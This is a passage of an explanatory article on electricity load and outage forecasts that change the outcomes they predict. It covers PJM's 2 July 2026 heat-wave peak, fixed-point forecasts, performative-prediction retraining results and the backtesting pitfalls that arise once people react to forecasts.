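# AI forecasts that change what they predict: feedback loops in electricity load and outage forecasting

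## How grid forecasts are used and how they can change what happens

A self-influencing forecast is one that changes the quantity it predicts, because people or machines act on it. Forecasts of electricity demand, electricity prices and equipment failure can all have this effect. Suppose a grid operator predicts very high demand for tomorrow afternoon. Factories see the prediction and switch off furnaces, some to earn a payment and some to avoid a charge, so demand is lower than predicted. The forecast may still have been a good estimate of what would have happened if everyone had ignored it. A forecast is self-defeating when the reaction moves the outcome away from it, as in this example, and self-fulfilling when the reaction moves the outcome towards it.

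Grids depend heavily on forecasts because they store almost no electricity. IEEE's *Load forecasting* states that power stations must generate electricity at the instant customers consume it. Transmission lines store nothing, and in most large regions batteries hold only a small share of a day's use. When customers draw more power than generators supply, the spinning machines on the system slow down and the frequency of the alternating current (60 cycles per second in North America, 50 in Europe) falls. Automatic controls correct a small dip, but a large one trips protective equipment, which disconnects customers or power stations to protect the rest of the system. Some plants need many hours to start, so someone has to use a forecast to decide the day before which of them will run.

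### Who forecasts what

Engineers call demand on the grid "load" and measure it in megawatts (MW). Grid operators, which balance a region's supply and demand, forecast load over several horizons. Forecasts from minutes to an hour ahead support real-time balancing, according to IEEE, while those from an hour to a week ahead guide the choice of plants to start and bidding in day-ahead markets. The grid operator ISO New England produces its first hourly forecast for the current day and the next six days by 05:30, under a procedure it treats as the basis for planning reliable operation.

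Grid operators and utilities also forecast load years ahead. ISO-NE says its long-range forecasts supply the starting assumptions for markets and planning studies. Traders, battery owners and large customers forecast prices, or buy price forecasts from specialist firms. Owners of power stations and lines estimate which transformers, cables or turbines are likely to fail. Local utilities predict how many customers a storm will cut off, so they can position repair crews beforehand.

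Machine learning, in which a model learns relationships from past data, is used daily for some of this work. The best documented cases concern load. Hydro-Québec, Quebec's public utility, put deep neural networks into production for load forecasting in October 2023 after five years of research, Verdict reports. It uses AI for forecasts up to 36 hours ahead and for hourly forecasts 10 to 12 days ahead, according to Power Technology. The utility also kept older models, and during a heatwave on 22 May 2024 the oldest of them failed to predict that load would not drop as usual, so an operator had to step in.

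New England's grid operator, ISO-NE, is the other well-described example. Its short-term procedure combines a neural network with a "similar day" method, which looks up past days with comparable conditions. For the long-range forecast, ISO-NE trains 25 models for each zone, one for the day's total energy and one for each hour, on nine to ten years of history. *Prototype Methodology for 7-Day Probabilistic Load Forecast* (Roberts, 2026), presented in March, describes a newer prototype that feeds many possible versions of the coming weather through three sets of 25 neural networks. The prototype is meant to show how uncertain the load forecast is rather than to improve it.

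ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a review by the operator that manages 90% of Texas's load, describes two forecasting tools already in use. One predicts how much energy the grid's batteries hold, and the other predicts the consumption of large flexible loads, which are big customers that can cut their use quickly. Both forecast from two hours to a week ahead and update every hour. The review lists forecasts of price-responsive demand, forced outages and 4CP behaviour (customers cutting use to lower their share of Texas transmission charges) only as potential uses, so several of the applications that deal most directly with reactions were still proposals in August 2025.

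It is often hard to tell whether a particular grid forecast counts as AI. *Long-Term Operational Planning Using Scenario-Based System Load Forecasting* (2026) describes how Dominion, a utility in Virginia, tests a range of statistical and machine-learning models and keeps whichever best predicts data it was not trained on, which can be an older statistical method. Research is also ahead of practice. *Extending Load Forecasting from Zonal Aggregates to Individual Nodes* (2025) proposes forecasts for every connection point on a transmission system and suggests that operators first run them alongside their existing system.

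### One hot day: 2 July 2026

PJM Interconnection runs the grid for 67 million people in all or parts of 13 eastern and midwestern US states and the District of Columbia. In May, PJM's *Summer Outlook 2026* (2026) put expected summer peak demand at about 156,400 MW. To meet it, PJM had roughly 180,200 MW of generating capacity and 7,800 MW of contracted demand response. Demand response means customers cutting or shifting their electricity use for payment, to avoid a charge, or on request.

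The forecast for the day itself began to change behaviour almost a week early. By 26 June PJM had published expected peaks for each day from 29 June to 2 July and issued a Hot Weather Alert, which the American Public Power Association (2026) describes as a signal to generation and transmission staff to prepare. Customers did not have to do anything. On 29 June PJM also called equipment back from maintenance, according to *The Record We Won't Know for Sixty Days* by the pseudonymous blogger kilovar1959 (2026). Up to this point people were acting on supply, so there was no reason for the load to change.

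Traders used the forecast next. In a day-ahead market, a retail supplier that expects its customers to run their air conditioners hard buys more power in advance, since covering a shortfall on the day could cost far more. Generators offer plants they might otherwise leave idle. Through these purchases and offers, the load forecast affects the price of power. This describes ordinary practice, not any particular firm's trades that week.

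On the morning of 2 July, PJM said that demand could pass its 2006 record of 165,563 MW (DiGangi, 2026, *PJM anticipates new peak demand record as heat wave tests power grid*). It had also obtained federal approval to curtail data centres and other large loads as a last resort. Under its terms, loads above 50 MW would switch to their on-site generation, with exemptions for facilities such as hospitals and emergency call centres (FactSet, 2026, *Heat Wave Drives Near Record Load in PJM*).

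Conditions that afternoon were worse than a load forecast alone would have suggested. Generators tripped offline as demand neared its peak, and forced outages reached 18,100 MW, compared with a seasonal rate of 12,800 MW, according to ReliabilityFirst (2026), a regional reliability body. kilovar1959 reported a wholesale price of $1,139 per megawatt-hour at 17:01. PJM called on its pre-emergency demand response.

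For a factory, that call comes through a curtailment service provider, a firm that enrols customers and passes on the operator's instruction. PJM's *Estimated Demand Response Activity* (2026) distinguishes "load management", in which customers are paid for a standing commitment and must cut their load when PJM dispatches it, from "economic" demand response, in which they cut when the price makes it worthwhile. A factory may take part in both. To cut its load, the manager stops a production line, shifts a batch to the night or starts a generator, which lowers the factory's metered load.

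PJM's load peaked at 162,713 MW at 17:55. Dajewski (2026), in *June Hot Weather Operations*, presented PJM's operating committee with a preliminary "unrestricted" peak of 168,158 MW, which adds estimated demand response to the measured load. A spokesman told S&P Global that PJM needed 60 days to check the unrestricted figure.

### No-response load and response

The two PJM figures correspond roughly to two ideas that recur with every forecast of this kind. The no-response load is the demand that would have occurred had nobody acted on the forecast. The response is the change that acting on the forecast caused. In symbols,

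metered load = no-response load + response,

where the response is negative when people cut back. With PJM's preliminary numbers, 162,713 = 168,158 − 5,445, so the response was a cut of about 5,400 MW. The American Public Power Association puts the demand response that PJM activated at approximately 6,000 MW, which is at least the same order of size.

Whether 2 July set a record depends on which peak is used, because the metered peak was below the 2006 record and the estimated unrestricted peak was above it. *Hot Weather Operations and Load Management Events, July 2-3* (Baker, 2026) lists among the day's successes that the forecast performed well for a record peak, but how well it performed also depends on which peak it is compared with.

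Once people have acted, no one can measure what the load would have been without a response, so PJM's figure for it is only an estimate. The metered peak is an instantaneous reading and the unrestricted peak may cover a longer interval, so the difference between them is rough. An estimate of enrolled customers' cuts also misses people such as a shopkeeper who used less air conditioning after hearing the news. PJM dispatched demand response partly because of the load forecast, but also because generators had broken down and reserves were thin. Some of the 5,400 MW might therefore have appeared even if that morning's forecast had been much lower. The figure estimates the whole reaction, and the forecast's share of it is unknown.

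Planners have charted demand with and without intervention for years. The US Energy Information Administration's *Electric grid planners* (2011) plots expected peak demand as a solid line and, above it, a dotted line showing what it would be without demand response and new conservation programmes.

### Four channels from forecast to outcome

The hot day involved several kinds of action, taken at different speeds. The table sorts them into four channels. The last column gives tendencies inferred from what the actors want, not measured frequencies.

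| Channel | Who acts | How fast | Usual direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand | Factories, data centres, households, curtailment service providers | Minutes to a day | Self-defeating when the forecast is of high load |
| Market trading | Traders, retail suppliers, generators, battery owners | Minutes to days | Mixed; self-defeating for price spikes |
| Maintenance and emergency work | Owners of plants and lines, repair crews, grid operators | Hours to months | Self-defeating when the forecast is of failure or shortage |
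| Investment | Utilities, grid planners, developers, regulators | Years | Often self-fulfilling for load growth |

Forecasters sometimes encourage people to respond to a demand forecast. On 1 July 2026 New York's grid operator published a "baseline" peak forecast of 32,410 MW for the next day and, in the same notice, suggested that people raise their thermostats and postpone using large appliances (NYISO, 2026). Anyone who followed the advice helped to make the forecast too high. Private forecasters can have a similar effect. In *Load at Play*, Nieboer (2026) writes that his team sent alerts to customers before a Texas record on 22 July and that some large users were probably cutting back in response. He works for the firm that issues the alerts, however, and offers no measurement.

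Trading is harder to classify because it can move prices away from a forecast or towards it. If battery owners expect a price spike at six o'clock, they save their charge until then, and the extra supply flattens the spike. But when many bidders use the same price forecast to judge what a fair bid is, their bids can move the price towards the forecast. Which effect is stronger depends on the market's rules and on how many participants share a forecast.

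Maintenance schedules depend on load forecasts as much as on engineering. Owners take lines and power stations out of service when they expect demand to be low, and a forecast of heat can cancel the work. Dajewski (2026) reported in *Hot Weather Operations* that PJM recalled transmission and generation outages in May 2026 ahead of unseasonal heat. Returning equipment to service makes a shortage less likely. Similarly, if a model flags a transformer as likely to fail and the owner replaces it, the transformer does not fail in service. Postponing maintenance may cause problems later, because the equipment keeps ageing. Bloomberg's *Intense Heat Strains Power Grids for 100 Million North Americans* described the scheduling conflict in September 2026, when heat arrived just as plants were due to go offline for autumn repairs and PJM had nearly 37 gigawatts (37,000 MW) out of service.

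A forecast of load growth can also help bring that growth about over several years, through investment. A utility that expects large growth builds lines and substations, the new capacity lets data centres connect, and load rises. *Long-Term Operational Planning Using Scenario-Based System Load Forecasting* describes growth nearly three times Dominion's historical peak and the new lines, transformers and substations it would require. A construction plan cannot show whether building creates demand or only permits demand that was coming anyway. Over the same years, a forecast of shortage can prevent the shortage if developers respond by building power stations.

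### Drift, ordinary error and the weather

Most forecast errors are not caused by feedback from the forecast. In *When Predictions Shape Reality*, a review of research on self-influencing models, Fybish and Susnjak (2025) separate two reasons why the data a model faces may change. Exogenous drift comes from outside causes, such as an ageing population or a new industry moving in, while performative drift comes from the use of the model itself. Either can make a once-accurate model deteriorate, and one cannot tell from the error alone which is responsible. The two differ in whether the change would have happened if nobody had seen the forecast.

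Load sometimes falls or shifts for reasons other than a forecast. PJM's peak of 141,533 MW on 2 September 2026 was below the initial forecast because storms crossed the region (PJM, 2026). *July Hot Weather Operations* (Dajewski, 2026) lists wildfire smoke among the difficulties of mid-July because it affected both load and solar output. That same month, a transmission fault in Northern Virginia led data centres to move more than 3,000 MW onto backup generation within seconds, according to Nieboer. Forecasts can also be wrong without any drift. Modern short-term methods are accurate on average but can struggle in extreme events such as the winter storm of December 2022, according to EPRI's *Load Forecasting Initiative*, a research programme of the US power industry.

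On 2 July, demand response coincided with the approach of a holiday weekend. Baker names the holiday and "possible saturation" as modelling problems. Saturation presumably means that air conditioners already running at full power cannot draw much more as the temperature rises. An analyst who attributed the whole gap between forecast and metered load to customers' reactions would be counting the holiday's effect as demand response.

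Forecasting a temperature of 38 degrees does not warm the air, and Fybish and Susnjak cite weather prediction as a field where feedback loops are less prevalent. The forecast still affects the grid, because it feeds the load models, prompts alerts and leads some people to cool a building early or close it for the day. These reactions don't change the thermometer reading used to check the temperature forecast, but they are included in the metered load used to check the load forecast.

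## When a published forecast can still come true

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that published economic forecasts defeat themselves. *Performative Prediction*, a survey by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), summarises his reasoning that a forecast with enough authority and reach causes economic activity that changes the outcome being predicted. Morgenstern concluded that economic theory and statistics alone could not produce valid forecasts of the economy. He thought this difficulty affected predictions about society in general, but not predictions about nature. Load forecasts are social predictions in this sense, because a factory can switch off in response to one.

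Two replies appeared in 1954. In *The Predictability of Social Events*, Grunberg and Modigliani studied prices and distinguished private predictions, which have no influence on events, from public predictions, which can change them. Herbert Simon studied election forecasts, which can draw voters towards the leading candidate or towards the one who is behind. All three economists accepted that publishing a forecast alters the outcome, but argued that a forecaster who allows for this can still, in principle, publish a forecast that comes true.

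### A hot day with 80 GW of demand

An invented example shows how. Suppose that the no-response load at the peak of a hot day is 80 GW (80,000 MW). Customers begin to cut their use when the published forecast exceeds 76 GW, and for each gigawatt above 76 they cut k gigawatts. If F is the published forecast and R(F) is the load that follows, then

R(F) = 80 − k × (F − 76) when F is above 76, and R(F) = 80 otherwise.

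Suppose k is 0.5 and a forecaster with a perfect estimate of the no-response load publishes that estimate, 80 GW. Customers cut 0.5 × 4 = 2 GW, the load comes to 78 GW, and the forecast looks 2 GW too high. Publishing 78 GW instead would also miss, because customers would then cut only 1 GW and the load would come to 79 GW.

A published forecast comes true if it is a fixed point, where F = R(F). Solving F = 80 − 0.5 × (F − 76) gives F = 118/1.5, or about 78.67 GW. When the forecaster publishes 78.67 GW, customers cut 1.33 GW and the load is 78.67 GW. For any positive k, the fixed point is 76 + 4/(1 + k).

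The accurate forecast leads to a higher peak than the inaccurate one. Publishing a forecast of 80 GW brings the peak down to 78 GW, while publishing the correct 78.67 GW leaves it 0.67 GW higher, about the output of a large generating unit. An operator short of generation might therefore prefer the inaccurate forecast. But it could not rely on this for long, since customers who notice that forecasts are always too high may start to discount them.

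### What continuity contributes

Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon needed R to be continuous, meaning that a small enough change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump. They also needed the outcome to stay within limits, which is a reasonable assumption for load. When the forecast is a single number, the argument uses the intermediate value theorem. The gap between the load and the forecast is R(F) − F. At a forecast of 76 the load is 80, so the gap is +4. At a forecast of 80 the load is 78, so the gap is −2. If R is continuous, the gap must pass through zero at some forecast between 76 and 80, and that forecast is correct.

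Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends the result to forecasts of several numbers, such as 24 hourly loads published at once. The theorem guarantees that any continuous rule that maps each point of a closed, bounded region without holes to a point in the same region leaves at least one point unchanged. For hourly loads, that point is a day's forecast that comes true in every hour.

Continuity shows that a correct forecast exists, but not how to find it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, stresses how much a forecaster would have to know. The forecaster needs the whole function R, including how far people will believe the forecast, because each level of belief has its own fixed point. If half the customers in the example ignore forecasts, k falls to 0.25 and the fixed point rises to 79.2. A forecaster who still assumes k is 0.5 publishes 78.67,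 and the load comes to 79.33.

Uncertainty can remove the guarantee that a correct forecast exists. In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) extended Grunberg and Modigliani's work to a model of market exchange under uncertainty. He found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data. Because he modeled a market, his result applies more directly to price forecasts than to load forecasts. In *Predictability and Reflexivity*, Grunberg (1986) claimed only that at least one correct prediction exists in most cases of self-defeating public predictions.

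### When no single number is correct

Reactions on a grid can be abrupt. Suppose customers now ignore small differences in the forecast, but a forecast of 78 GW or more triggers contracts under which they cut exactly 3 GW. The load is then 80 GW if the forecast is below 78 GW, and 77 GW otherwise. No forecast can come true, because 80 and 77 are the only possible outcomes and forecasting either one produces the other. In terms of the proof, the gap jumps from just over +2 to −1 at 78 and never equals zero.

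The forecaster can still minimize the error by publishing 78 GW. The load is then 77 GW, so the forecast is off by only 1 GW. Forecasts just below 78 GW are off by slightly more than 2 GW.

Spreading out the triggers largely restores continuity. Suppose the 3 GW belongs to 300 customers with 10 MW each, and their triggers are evenly spaced between 77 and 79 GW. The load then falls in 10 MW steps, and a forecast of about 78.2 GW comes true to within about one step. A forecaster might not find that number by trial and error, though, because the reaction is steep, with customers cutting 1.5 GW for each extra gigawatt of forecast within that range.

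A jump in the other direction can create a second correct forecast. Suppose a region's load will grow by 4 GW over ten years without a new transmission line. A growth forecast of 6 GW or more would persuade the regulator to approve the line, which would bring in another 5 GW of data centres. A forecast of 4 GW would then come true, and so would a forecast of 9 GW. Comparing either forecast with the outcome would show no error, and would not show that the forecast had decided whether the line went ahead.

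Palacio-Vera connects the direction of the reaction to two types of people. "Hermits" do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers who avoid a road they think will be busy. "Trackers" do what they expect others to do, like depositors in a bank run. In his model, people revise their expectations after each forecast error. If a significant share of people are hermits, a correct public forecast is possible whenever a correct private one is, even if the forecaster does not know how far people believe her. She therefore needs to know less than the 1954 argument required. If everyone is a tracker and fully believes the forecast, a correct public forecast is possible even when no correct private one is.

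### Retraining on the last outcome

Forecasters don't know R, so they correct their models using what happened. The simplest way is to publish the load observed after one forecast as the next forecast for a similar day. The table shows the published forecasts in GW, starting at 80.

| Forecast | k = 0.5 | k = 1.2 | Fixed 3 GW cut at 78 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Second | 78 | 75.2 | 77 |
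| Third | 79 | 80 | 80 |
| Fourth | 78.5 | 75.2 | 77 |
| Fifth | 78.75 | 80 | 80 |
| Fixed point | 78.67 | 77.82 | None |

With k = 0.5, the forecasts swing above and below the fixed point, but each error is half the previous one. With k = 1.2, they end up in a permanent cycle between 80 and 75.2. A forecast of 80 makes customers cut 4.8 GW, so the load is 75.2. That becomes the next forecast, and because it is below 76, nobody cuts and the load returns to 80. A forecast of 77.82 would be correct, but this procedure does not reach it. Starting closer to the fixed point only delays the cycle. If the first forecast is 78, the errors grow by a fifth each time, and after 13 retrainings the forecast drops below 76 and the cycle begins.

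The theory of performative prediction generalises this example to machine-learning models. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, describe a model by its parameters, θ, which in the example are just the number F. They write D(θ) for the probability distribution of the data that appear once the model is in use. The loss, ℓ(Z; θ), measures how badly the model does on one observation Z; a common choice is the squared difference between forecast and outcome. The performative risk is the model's average loss on the data that its own use produces:

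PR(θ) = average of ℓ(Z; θ), with Z drawn from D(θ).

Ordinary machine learning searches for the best model parameters, θ, on a fixed data distribution. Here θ appears twice because changing the model also changes the data.

Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if no other model has a lower average loss on the data that this model produces, so retraining returns the same model. They call a model performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk, which is a model's average loss on the data that it produces itself. In the 80 GW example with a gradual reaction, the fixed point is both stable and optimal because its error is zero. With the fixed 3 GW cut, no stable forecast exists and the optimal forecast is 78 GW. Perdomo and colleagues give a simpler example of the same kind, in which the outcome is 1 if the forecast is below one half and 0 otherwise, so retraining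 alternates between 1 and 0.

They prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable point if

ε < γ/β.

- ε is the sensitivity of the data to the model. When the parameters change by one unit, the distribution of the data moves by at most ε units. Perdomo and colleagues measure the movement by the earth mover's distance, which is the average distance one would have to shift probability to turn one distribution into the other.
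- β is the smoothness of the loss. The slope of the loss with respect to θ changes by at most β when either the parameters or the data change by one unit.
- γ is the strength of the loss's curvature. The loss must curve upwards at least as sharply as a parabola whose second derivative is γ, so that it has one clear minimum.

In the load example, the squared loss is (y − F)², where y is the load, and its slope with respect to F is 2(F − y). A change of 1 GW in F or in y changes this slope by 2, so β = 2. The second derivative is also 2, so γ = 2 and γ/β = 1. Raising the forecast by 1 GW lowers the load by at most k GW, so ε = k and the condition becomes k < 1. The same condition applies when weather makes the load uncertain, as long as the forecast shifts the distribution of possible loads without changing its shape.

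In this case, two forecasts that differ by 1 GW lead to loads that differ by at most k GW, and those loads become the next two forecasts. If k is below 1, any two starting forecasts move closer together at every retraining and end up at the same point. With k = 0.5, a forecaster who starts at 80 GW is within 0.01 GW of that stable point after eight retrainings. In general, each retraining multiplies the distance from the stable point by at most εβ/γ.

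Perdomo and colleagues also show that retraining can fail to converge if any one of the conditions fails. It can still converge when the sensitivity condition fails, because that condition depends on the steepest reaction anywhere in the range of possible forecasts. For example, if customers cut 0.5 GW for each extra gigawatt forecast between 76 and 79 GW, but 2 GW for each one above 79, the condition fails. Retraining from 80 GW still settles at 78.67 GW, because the swings shrink until they stay below 79 GW, where customers react less. The guarantee is weaker when the forecaster has only a finite sample of outcomes to learn from. The sensitivity must then be below half of γ/β, and Perdomo and colleagues prove only that the model gets close to the stable point.

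Few real forecasters would retrain on a single day's data when, like ISO-NE, they have years of it. Averaging over past outcomes damps the oscillation. If the forecaster in the k = 1.2 case publishes the average of all the loads observed so far, her forecasts run 80, 75.2, 77.6, 77.76 and 77.79, approaching the fixed point at 77.82. Moving the forecast only halfway towards the latest outcome has a similar effect. But a model trained on a long history takes years to adjust when customers start reacting more strongly.

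Performative prediction in its basic form also assumes that the environment has no memory, which is rarely true of grids. *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a survey by Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), describes this as the environment reacting to each model as if it were the first one deployed. A factory manager who has sat through three false alarms is unlikely to react to the fourth as she did to the first. The values of k used here are also invented. A real value cannot be estimated from a single event, such as PJM's hot day of 2 July 2026, because nobody can tell how much larger the cut would have been if the forecast had been 1 GW higher.

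### Strong reactions

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, published in July, examines retraining when people react strongly. He assumes that the average outcome has two parts:

average outcome = s + b × forecast.

Here s, which he calls the stable signal, is the part that doesn't depend on the model, and b is the strength and direction of the feedback. The load example fits this form if forecasts and loads are measured in gigawatts above 76. The stable signal is then 4, the no-response load minus 76, and b is −k. Forecasts are self-fulfilling when b is positive.

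With squared loss, Hardt shows that plain retraining converges when b is between −1 and 1, and otherwise fails unless it starts exactly at the fixed point. This result covers every case in his model, whereas Perdomo and colleagues give a sufficient condition for a much wider class of models. The correct forecast is s/(1 − b), so self-fulfilling feedback can greatly magnify a small signal. If 4 GW of growth would happen anyway and each forecast gigawatt brings another 0.5 GW, the forecast that comes true is 8 GW. At 0.9 GW per forecast gigawatt, it is 40 GW.

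Hardt's main addition is a way to make retraining converge when the feedback is stronger than this. The forecaster adds a penalty for large forecasts, δ × forecast², to the squared error. Machine-learning engineers routinely use such penalties, called regularisation, to stop models from fitting noise. Here the penalty damps the feedback, so retraining converges whenever the size of b is below 1 + δ, and a large enough δ makes it converge however strong the reaction is.

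The penalty biases the forecast. If k = 1.2, δ = 0.5, and the penalty applies to the forecast's distance above 76 GW, retraining settles on a forecast of 77.48 GW, while the load that follows is 78.22 GW. This replaces a permanent swing between 80 and 75.2 GW with a permanent error of about 0.74 GW. A forecaster who knows k can correct the bias by multiplying the forecast's distance above 76 GW by (1 + δ + k)/(1 + k), which gives the true fixed point of 77.82 GW.

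Hardt also shows that the forecaster can work out k from two retrainings. Without a penalty and with k = 0.5, the first three forecasts are 80, 78 and 79. The changes are −2 and +1, and their ratio, −0.5, is b. She can then calculate the fixed point and publish 78.67 without waiting for the retraining to settle. This works even if retraining would never settle, provided that the reaction is a straight line over the range of forecasts. With k = 1.2 and a start at 80, the forecasts are 80, 75.2 and 80, and the ratio gives the wrong value of k, 1, because customers stop reacting below 76.

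Weather is a bigger obstacle on a real grid. In the k = 0.5 example, if the second day is slightly hotter, so that the no-response load is 81 instead of 80, the forecasts become 80, 78 and 80, and the forecaster estimates k at 1, twice its true value. Hardt acknowledges that the method fails without further assumptions if the stable signal or the feedback changes over time. Distinguishing the reaction from the weather in past data is a separate problem.

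Hardt's result about strong feedback may also not hold for a day's load profile. If customers react equally strongly in every hour, penalised retraining finds the right shape for the 24 hourly forecasts but the wrong scale. Customers are more likely to react at five in the afternoon than at three in the morning, however, and Hardt shows that when the strength of the reaction varies, the stable forecast can differ in shape from the stable signal. He proves these results for a model and does not test them on power grid data.

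### Forecasts that are right on average

The abrupt 3 GW cut had no correct forecast, but a forecaster can still be right on average by randomising. Suppose she publishes 78 GW on two days out of three, chosen at random, and 77.99 GW on the others. The load is 77 GW on the days she publishes 78 GW and 80 GW on the others, so it averages 78 GW, which is almost exactly the average of her forecasts.

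Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves a general version of this for calibrated forecasts. A probability forecast is calibrated if, for instance, rain falls on 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. Perdomo also requires the errors to average out within many different groups of cases, such as hot days or weekends. He shows that a forecaster can always find such forecasts efficiently, however people react, as long as the outcome stays within fixed limits. The reaction can even jump at a threshold, which Perdomo and colleagues had to rule out in 2020 to prove that retraining converges.

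The proof relies on algorithms that keep the average error close to zero even when an opponent sees each forecast before choosing the outcome. They therefore also work when the public merely reacts to the forecast. One of them, K29, keeps a running total of past errors and gives more weight to those from similar situations and similar forecasts. It then publishes a number at which the total is zero, so past overestimates and underestimates balance. In the example, forecasts below 78 have always been too low and forecasts of 78 or more too high, so such a method should hover around 78. To get a finished forecasting rule, Perdomo runs the algorithm for many rounds and then, for each new forecast, randomly picks one of the rules it used along the way.

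The guaranteed limit on error shrinks with the square root of the number of rounds, so making it ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many rounds. This is slow for load forecasting. If the load can range over 40 GW, the part of Perdomo's bound that comes from random sampling is still more than 14 GW after a year of daily forecasts, at 95% confidence. The bound shrinks even more slowly for someone who forecasts only the yearly peak, because they get one round a year. Actual errors may be far smaller than this worst-case bound.

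Perdomo also explains why calibrated forecasts can be undesirable. In the example above, the randomised forecasts are wrong by about 1 GW on two days and 2 GW on the third, so their average squared error is about 2. A forecast of 78 GW every day would always be 1 GW too high, but its average squared error would be 1. The calibrated forecaster cannot discover this from her own records. The average load on the days she observed was 78 GW, so no other constant forecast would have had a lower squared error against those loads.

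Perdomo's own example is more extreme. It concerns a yes-or-no event whose probability stays close to whatever the forecaster announces. If she announces 50% or less, the true probability is one percentage point higher, and if she announces more than 50%, it is one point lower, so no single announcement is correct. Switching at random between 50% and slightly above 50% is calibrated in the limit but uninformative, because the event then happens about half the time. The average squared error is 0.25, the worst possible in this example. Announcing 0% would make the event happen only 1% of the time, with an average squared error of 0.01. Perdomo proves that for yes-or-no outcomes his kind of calibration also implies performative stability, so a forecast can be calibrated and stable and still have the highest possible performative risk.

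### The steering problem

In Perdomo's example, the forecaster does better by announcing 0% because the announcement makes the event predictable. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering and distinguish it from learning. They compare the model now in use, φ, with a possible replacement, θ, and split the performative risk of θ into its average loss on the current data, D(φ), and the change in that loss when the data move to D(θ). A forecaster can reduce the first part by learning to predict the world as it is, and the second by steering the world to a state that is easier to predict.

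Contracted demand response can allow a published forecast to come true. Suppose tomorrow's peak without demand response is equally likely to be 76 or 84 GW, depending on whether a sea breeze arrives. The grid has enough generation to meet 84 GW. Customers ignore any forecast below 81 GW. If the forecast is 81 GW or higher, contracts oblige some of them to cut their use as much as necessary to keep the peak at or below 81 GW.

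The honest forecast is the average, 80 GW. It is wrong by 4 GW either way, so its average squared error is 16. If the forecaster announces 81 instead, the contracts take effect. The peak is 76 on a day with a breeze, so she is wrong by 5, but on a day without one the customers hold the peak at 81 and she is exactly right. Her average squared error is 12.5. In Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's terms, moving from 80 to 81 raises her error on the existing data from 16 to 17, and steering lowers it by 4.5 to 12.5.

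A forecaster paid for accuracy would therefore announce 81. On half of those days, her forecast would lead factories to cut 3 GW that the grid could have supplied, and somebody would have to pay them for the cut. In the language of performative prediction, 80 is stable and 81 is optimal. A forecaster who simply retrained would not stay at 81. The peaks that follow that announcement average 78.5, so retraining would move her forecast back below the trigger and then to 80.

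A forecast can steer the outcome even without a threshold. Perdomo and colleagues use the example of a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. As an illustration, suppose the chance of heads is 70% plus a fifth of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 50%. A forecast of 75% then comes true. A forecast of 83% raises the chance only to 77%, so it is too high. But the average squared error falls slightly, from 0.188 to 0.183, because the higher forecast makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict.

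When the reaction to a forecast is weak, the gains from steering are limited. Perdomo and colleagues prove that, under suitable conditions on the loss, the distance between any stable model and any optimal one is at most proportional to ε, the strength of the reaction. The forecaster's reach matters too, because it limits how many people can react. A grid operator's forecast can trigger contracts across a region, while a trader's private forecast cannot steer the load through other people's reactions.

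Sometimes a forecast is meant to change the outcome. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe school districts that predict which pupils are unlikely to graduate so that staff can help them and prove the predictions wrong. A grid operator that warns of a shortage similarly hopes to prevent it. Perdomo notes that a forecaster can choose a loss that rewards a particular outcome instead of accuracy. An operator could judge the forecast by the height of the peak, for example, or by the total cost of power and cuts. Rewarding low peaks alone would create another bad incentive, since in the gradual 80 GW example a false forecast of 90 GW would bring the load down to 73 GW. Conditional forecasts give a separate number for each action that might follow, so an operator can compare the actions without choosing one misleading number.

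It is also hard for an auditor to tell whether a forecaster has found the best forecast. Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that an auditor can check whether a model is stable using only the data it produces, but to certify that it is optimal, the auditor would have to know what data every other model would have produced if used. Simple checks do catch some steering. For example, the forecaster who announced 81 was too high by 2.5 GW on average, and an auditor would notice that bias. But suppose her employer also controlled enough batteries to charge on the breezy days and bring the peak up to 81. Every forecast would then be exactly right, and the errors would not show that the cuts and the charging had served only to make the forecast come true.

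## Why past records cannot fully validate such a forecast

Forecasters usually backtest a new model by giving it the inputs from past days, such as temperatures and the day of the week, and comparing its forecasts with the metered loads. This works for a forecast that nobody acts on, as long as the future resembles the past. When people do act on forecasts, the metered loads depend partly on what the operator published at the time. The backtest then measures how accurately the new model predicts loads that followed a different forecast, but the operator needs to know how accurate the model will be when people are reacting to its own forecasts.

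In the 80 GW example, load would be 80 GW if customers did not respond to the forecast, but they cut half a gigawatt for each gigawatt of forecast above 76 GW. Suppose the operator published 80 GW on many such days and the meters recorded 78 GW each time. A backtest on those records would favor a new model that forecasts 78 GW, which has no error, over one that forecasts the fixed point, 78.67 GW, which is off by 0.67 GW. If the operator published the first model's forecast, however, load would be 79 GW and the forecast would be 1 GW too low, while the second model's forecast would be exactly right once published.

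### Three validation errors

The simplest error is to score a forecast of no-response load against metered load, which counts the customers' response as the forecaster's mistake. In the example, a perfect estimate of 80 GW appears to miss by 2 GW, while a wrong estimate of 78 GW would appear to miss by only 1 GW. The perfect estimate's apparent error is 4k, so it grows as customers respond more strongly. *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…* (Lenert, Matheny and Walsh, 2019) describes the same pattern in medicine, where a model appears to degrade faster the better it and the treatments it prompts work. An operator can instead score the forecast against an estimate of no-response load, such as PJM's unrestricted peak, but any error in that estimate then counts against the forecast.

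A forecaster can also go wrong by training a model on loads that earlier forecasts have changed. A model trained on the record above will predict 78 GW for such a day. That prediction is correct only while the operator keeps publishing 80 GW, and the operator will stop doing so once it adopts the new model. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2020) analyses this problem for medical risk scores. In one of its examples, a score shows that a drug raises the risk of emergency admission. Doctors respond by taking patients off the drug, so admissions fall. Analysts then fit a new score to the patients' original prescriptions and their later admissions, and it underestimates the drug's danger. If the new score replaces the old one, doctors no longer get the warning that protected those patients.

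Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, calculate how much accuracy such a model loses. For a straight-line reaction of strength k and squared error, the average squared error rises by

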